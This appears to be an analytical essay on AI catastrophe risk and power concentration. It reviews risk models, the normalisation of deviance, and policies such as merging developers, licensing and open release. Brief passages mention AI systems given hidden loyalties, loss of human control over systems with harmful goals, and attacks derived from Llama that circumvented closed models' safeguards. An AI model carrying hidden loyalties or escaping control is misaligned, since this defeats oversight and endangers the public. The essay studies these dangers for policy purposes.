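| Use of probability | Calculated from assumed payoffs | Anything from an overall estimate to a refusal to give one |
| Evidence | Market data, experiments, interviews, records of policymaking | Past accidents, tests of AI systems and evidence about single steps, since nobody has observed the final outcome |

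The division is not strict. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, starts from incentives and ends with a probability of disaster.

Some analyses of catastrophe also estimate a probability. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if technical limits stop AI's progress, if society bans dangerous AI, if powerful AI has harmless goals, or if safety measures work perfectly. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of failing even when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

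### How Sienicki and Sienicki trace a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, gives no such estimate. It treats each step towards extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment as a separate claim. For example, showing that an AI system can break into a power company's network supports only the start of a path to irreversible collapse. An analyst would still have to explain why a resulting blackout would spread worldwide, why engineers could not restore power, and why the survivors could never rebuild. Even a failure to recover within 50 years would not prove that recovery was impossible.

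They divide existential risk, meaning the risk of any of the three permanent outcomes, into two parts. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it leads to a permanent outcome. The second is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, for instance through gradual disempowerment. If the probability of a catastrophe is 10%, one in ten catastrophes leads to a permanent outcome, and the probability of reaching one without a catastrophe is 2%, the total is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 3%.

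This division helps avoid misjudging safeguards. Suppose a measure halves the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered. The probability of a permanent catastrophe falls only from 1% to 0.8%. The share of catastrophes that are permanent therefore rises from 10% to 16%, so recovery seems to become harder even though the measure makes people safer.

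### Why concentration alone does not establish catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority. Such authority leads to catastrophe only if something turns it into harm on a vast scale and the means of correcting it fail. Permanent disempowerment also requires people to lose every realistic way of regaining influence. A company with 90% of AI sales does not meet these conditions if a court can still break it up. Spreading AI widely is not necessarily safe either, because officials may find it harder to monitor.

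Expert surveys can blur this distinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, puts power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits in one category. One expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government, which used it for surveillance. An economist or a civil liberties lawyer could object to that arrangement immediately, but a catastrophe analyst would also need to know whether voters could end it.

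Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as a loss of influence by humanity, and say that an assessment would still have to specify how influence is distributed among people. This leaves open the case of a dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI, where a human would still direct civilisation but almost everyone else would have no say. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration covers this case because it concerns the disempowerment of a majority.

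### Sudden and accumulating disasters

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, typically because a superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal. An accumulative risk grows through smaller disruptions that weaken society until one more shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

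Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. A handful of technology companies control AI, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Corporate resistance to taxes helps block an adequate basic income. Fake media and constant surveillance destroy trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and governments struggling with unrest at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

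In this scenario, concentrated power helps to create a society that cannot cope with a blackout, though it does not cause the blackout itself. Grey and Segerie likewise list power concentration among accumulative risks. Power can also become concentrated suddenly, for instance in a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, instead of just disabling it. The takeover would be abrupt even if the automation that made it possible had taken years.

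One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid global effects of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that disruption can become permanent.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, but any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules. The system eventually became fragile enough for a shock to bring it down. If AI risk accumulates in this way, there is less reason to hope that a serious but limited accident will alert governments in time, because the collapse may come without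 one. Accumulative risk also complicates the calculation in *AI Survival Stories*. A technical limit on AI's abilities would prevent a takeover by superintelligence, but people could still make society fragile by using less capable systems everywhere.

Vredenburgh also shows why a rule against serious risks may fail to stop small risks from accumulating into a serious one. Suppose each new AI system adds a 0.1% chance of disaster and a regulator blocks any system that adds more than 1%. The regulator would approve every system, but after 100 of them the probability of disaster would be about 9.5%. Competition authorities face a similar problem when they review acquisitions one at a time, since each may be harmless on its own.

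### Why people leave known safeguards unused

A catastrophe analysis often includes a step where someone could have prevented the disaster but did not. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may recognise a risk and deploy its system anyway because it expects competitors to proceed. Institutional models can help specify when that is likely.

| Known safeguard | Why people may not use it | Where the explanation comes from |
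|---|---|---|
| Another round of safety tests | A rival could release its model first | Race models |
| A regulator's power to punish unsafe developers | Enforcement costs the agency more than it gains | Evolutionary games |
| An official's report of a failed test | The developer makes silence worth more than honesty | Laffont and Tirole's theory of capture |
| Shutting down a faulty system | Too many customers depend on the only supplier | Models of market concentration |

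In all these explanations, someone knows about the danger and has a reason to accept it. But people may also stop seeing it as a danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had recorded erosion of the space shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the problem seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

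Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that allow an organisation to drift in this way:

- Pressure to deliver forces people who urge caution to prove that a product is unsafe.
- Past success creates false assurance. If each release has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, ten safe releases in a row are still 66% likely.
- Specialised teams and layers of management keep warnings from people with the authority to act.
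- Regulators come to trust the industry and stop checking its work independently.

Barkett and colleagues' clearest example of failed oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees acting for the US aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. A flight-control program that relied on a single sensor later contributed to two fatal crashes. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide what to do about the results.

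This account calls for a different remedy from the race models. A fine may deter managers who knowingly take a risk, but it will have less effect on managers who sincerely believe their product is safe. Barkett and colleagues therefore want safety teams that can delay a release and do not report to the people under pressure to ship it. Their three cases all ended in well-documented disasters, so they show how organisations fail but not how often. A review of 33 studies found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which gives the account broader support.

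### Four policies on which the approaches can disagree

A policy can reduce the risk of accidents or misuse while concentrating power, or spread power while making dangerous AI harder to control.

| Policy | Effect on accidents and misuse | Effect on the distribution of power |
|---|---|---|
| Merging developers | Less racing at home, but perhaps a faster race between states | Removes rivals that could expose or resist an abuse |
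| Licensing | Can keep unsafe models off the market | Favours firms that can afford the fixed costs, and gives officials control over entry |
| Disclosing capabilities | Helps outsiders find dangers, but may also help rivals and attackers | Reduces the developer's advantage in information |
| Releasing models openly | Allows wider scrutiny, but ends the developer's control over use | Gives customers an alternative to the leading companies |

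### Merging developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, fewer teams are generally safer. Vipra and Korinek consider the safety risks of both competition and concentration. Competing developers may neglect safety research and release dangerous capabilities before society can prepare. A monopoly held by a responsible developer would then be better than breakneck competition, and officials might find a few developers easier to monitor.

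Concentration can also speed up dangerous development. A few companies with monopoly profits can afford more powerful models than many companies with small profits, and they may use their buying power to corner the supply of chips and researchers. If much of the economy depends on one model, that model's errors can affect many industries. Large profits also give developers more reason to capture their regulator. Vipra and Korinek do not determine which effects are stronger. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers while holding the leading developers to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

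Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which all Western development of artificial general intelligence moves into one project. This would largely end rivalry between companies, although teams within the project might still compete. Ending that rivalry would bring less benefit if regulation could restrain the companies, or if they competed to appear responsible by publishing safety research and examining each other's systems.

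The effect of a single US project on the race with China is uncertain. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and would gain another six by pooling its chips. It could use the 18-month lead to pause for safety work. If China responded by pooling its own resources and gained eight months, the lead would shrink to ten. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target for spies.

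The effect on power is clearer. Without competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover that insiders had given an AI system a hidden loyalty. The sole project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. The project would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought considers limiting these dangers by, for example, letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a powerful project might ignore such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

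Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. The answer is sensitive to the probabilities and to how bad each outcome is considered. Suppose several developers bring a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe and a 2% risk of a permanent dictatorship, and a merger would change these to 7% and 6%. If the two outcomes cannot both happen, the merger would raise the total risk from 12% to 13%. If it instead reduced the risk of catastrophe to 5%, the total would fall to 11%. Someone who considers dictatorship only half as bad as the catastrophe would favour the merger even with the original figures.

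*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay, argues that having even a few projects instead of one could reduce much of the concern about centralization. It says that the institution governing a single dominant project might pose "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

### Licensing

A licensing requirement can prevent a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model until it has passed tests. Every competitor must then meet the same minimum standard, so a careful developer does not lose business to one that skips the tests. Licensing prevents accidents only if the tests detect the relevant dangers and the regulator acts on the results.

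Licensing can also concentrate the market. A $50 million assessment would take 0.5% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. Korinek and Vipra think the European Union's AI Act could affect competition in both directions. Its transparency requirements may help newcomers understand and compete with established models, but its risk management and documentation duties may be hardest on small companies.

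A government could reduce this conflict by licensing only models with dangerous capabilities and paying for small developers' assessments with a levy on large developers. This would protect competition without the safety gap that exempting small developers would leave. Licensing also gives officials power over which companies survive, so it needs the same clear rules and right of appeal as export licences.

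### Disclosing capabilities

Disclosure can help prevent accidents by letting independent experts check a developer's claims. Customers and journalists also learn what powerful systems exist, which makes it harder for insiders to use them secretly. But publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. In the race models, disclosure can also make close rivals rush if a small lead is decisive.

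Giving different people different information reduces the conflict. A developer could tell the public that its model gives significant help with cyberattacks, give an official evaluator the full test results, and keep the successful instructions secret. The evaluator might misuse the extra information or come to depend on the developer. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying features of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full.

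### Releasing models openly

Open release limits a supplier's power because customers can run a model even if its developer raises prices or refuses to serve them. It also lets researchers inspect the model. But a developer can't recall every copy of a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Open release can also weaken the safeguards on other developers' models. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also circumvented the safety restrictions of leading closed models.

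Sienicki and Sienicki stress that analysts should compare what people can do with an AI model to what similar people could do without it. Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an attack with a newly published model. Publication adds 50 potential attackers if 950 could already do it with existing tools, but 950 if only 50 could. A government worried about both misuse and concentrated power might permit open release in the first case and delay it in the second until defences improve.

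### The case that attention to catastrophe helps incumbents

Catastrophe arguments can strengthen the leading developers even if everyone who makes them is sincere, because officials depend on these companies for evidence, and when no disaster happens, the public cannot tell whether a rule prevented one. Expensive tests, secrecy and limits on open models may reduce the danger, but they also make it harder for newcomers to compete.

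The leading companies can also present their own success as a safety measure. Vipra and Korinek note that anyone who believes these companies' stated commitments to safety might prudently prefer them to stay ahead of less careful rivals. They add that the profit motive works against those commitments.

Focusing on dramatic events may also divert attention from power that grows slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find a specific catastrophe easier to imagine and discuss than harm that builds up through everyday use. A country may become dependent on one company through a series of contracts and acquisitions, none of which looks alarming on its own.

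None of this shows that the dangers aren't real. Catastrophe arguments also support measures that would seriously harm incumbents, such as halting the most advanced AI development. To test whether a safety proposal mainly serves incumbents, one can look for a version that protects the public equally well without excluding competitors. Supporters who reject that version should be able to explain why it would be less safe.

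### The case that attention to power misses dangers under any owner

An AI system with harmful goals is unsafe even if a democratic government, a charity or a small company owns it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the risks from powerful AI affect everyone, whoever develops it. If humans lose control of such a system altogether, it may no longer matter how power had been distributed among them.

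Spreading a dangerous capability can also make misuse more likely. If ten organisations each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. With 1,000 organisations, it is 63%. Breaking up a monopoly would protect people from the monopolist but could increase this risk. Competition would offer little protection if one reckless user could harm everyone.

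This argument is strongest for dangers that a single mistake or attacker could cause. It is weaker where the owner's incentives affect how carefully people use a system, or where rivals and courts can stop an unsafe project. Barkett and colleagues' cases suggest that accidents depend partly on who has the authority to object. Ownership therefore matters for safety, but changing who owns a system does not replace technical safeguards.

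### The factual disputes beneath the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction, but much of it is about facts that future evidence could help settle.

The largest dispute is about the pace of AI progress. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expected AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* explains that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected more gradual change. If progress is gradual, courts and competitors have time to correct abuses, and people can learn from smaller accidents. A rapid loop would leave less time to prevent an accident or a seizure of power, so it does not by itself favour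 either approach.

Other disputes bear more directly on the four policies:

- **Competition and care.** If regulation can stop rivals from cutting corners, merging them brings little extra safety.
- **Limits on a central project.** If courts and legislators can restrain a single powerful project, merging developers is less dangerous to democracy.
- **Attack and defence.** Open release is safer if defenders benefit from a model at least as much as attackers do.
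- **The quality of tests.** Licensing is worth its cost to competition only if tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

### Policies that both sides can support

People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written jointly by the "AI 2027" group and their critics, supports transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track AI progress themselves. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems autonomously or improve itself without monitoring. These measures would make accidents less likely and make it harder for a small group to gain power unnoticed.

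Auditors need to be independent of both the company and the government in power. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who do not depend on a developer for access or funding. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain responsible for the release. That procedure could reveal a hidden loyalty as well as an ordinary fault.

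AI development can have central oversight without central ownership. Kasirzadeh recommends combining central oversight of advanced AI development with separate bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their findings. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats dispersed power and central safety functions as equally legitimate aims. Its proposals include competing public, private and open-source development, independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and expiry dates for any authority people give AI systems.

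Both sides also have reason to support backups, because institutions that share an AI supplier can fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend preserving human expertise and workable alternatives to AI systems. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A government could test whether its hospitals, banks and tax offices would keep working for a week without their largest AI supplier. The result would also indicate how much that supplier could demand by threatening to withdraw its service.
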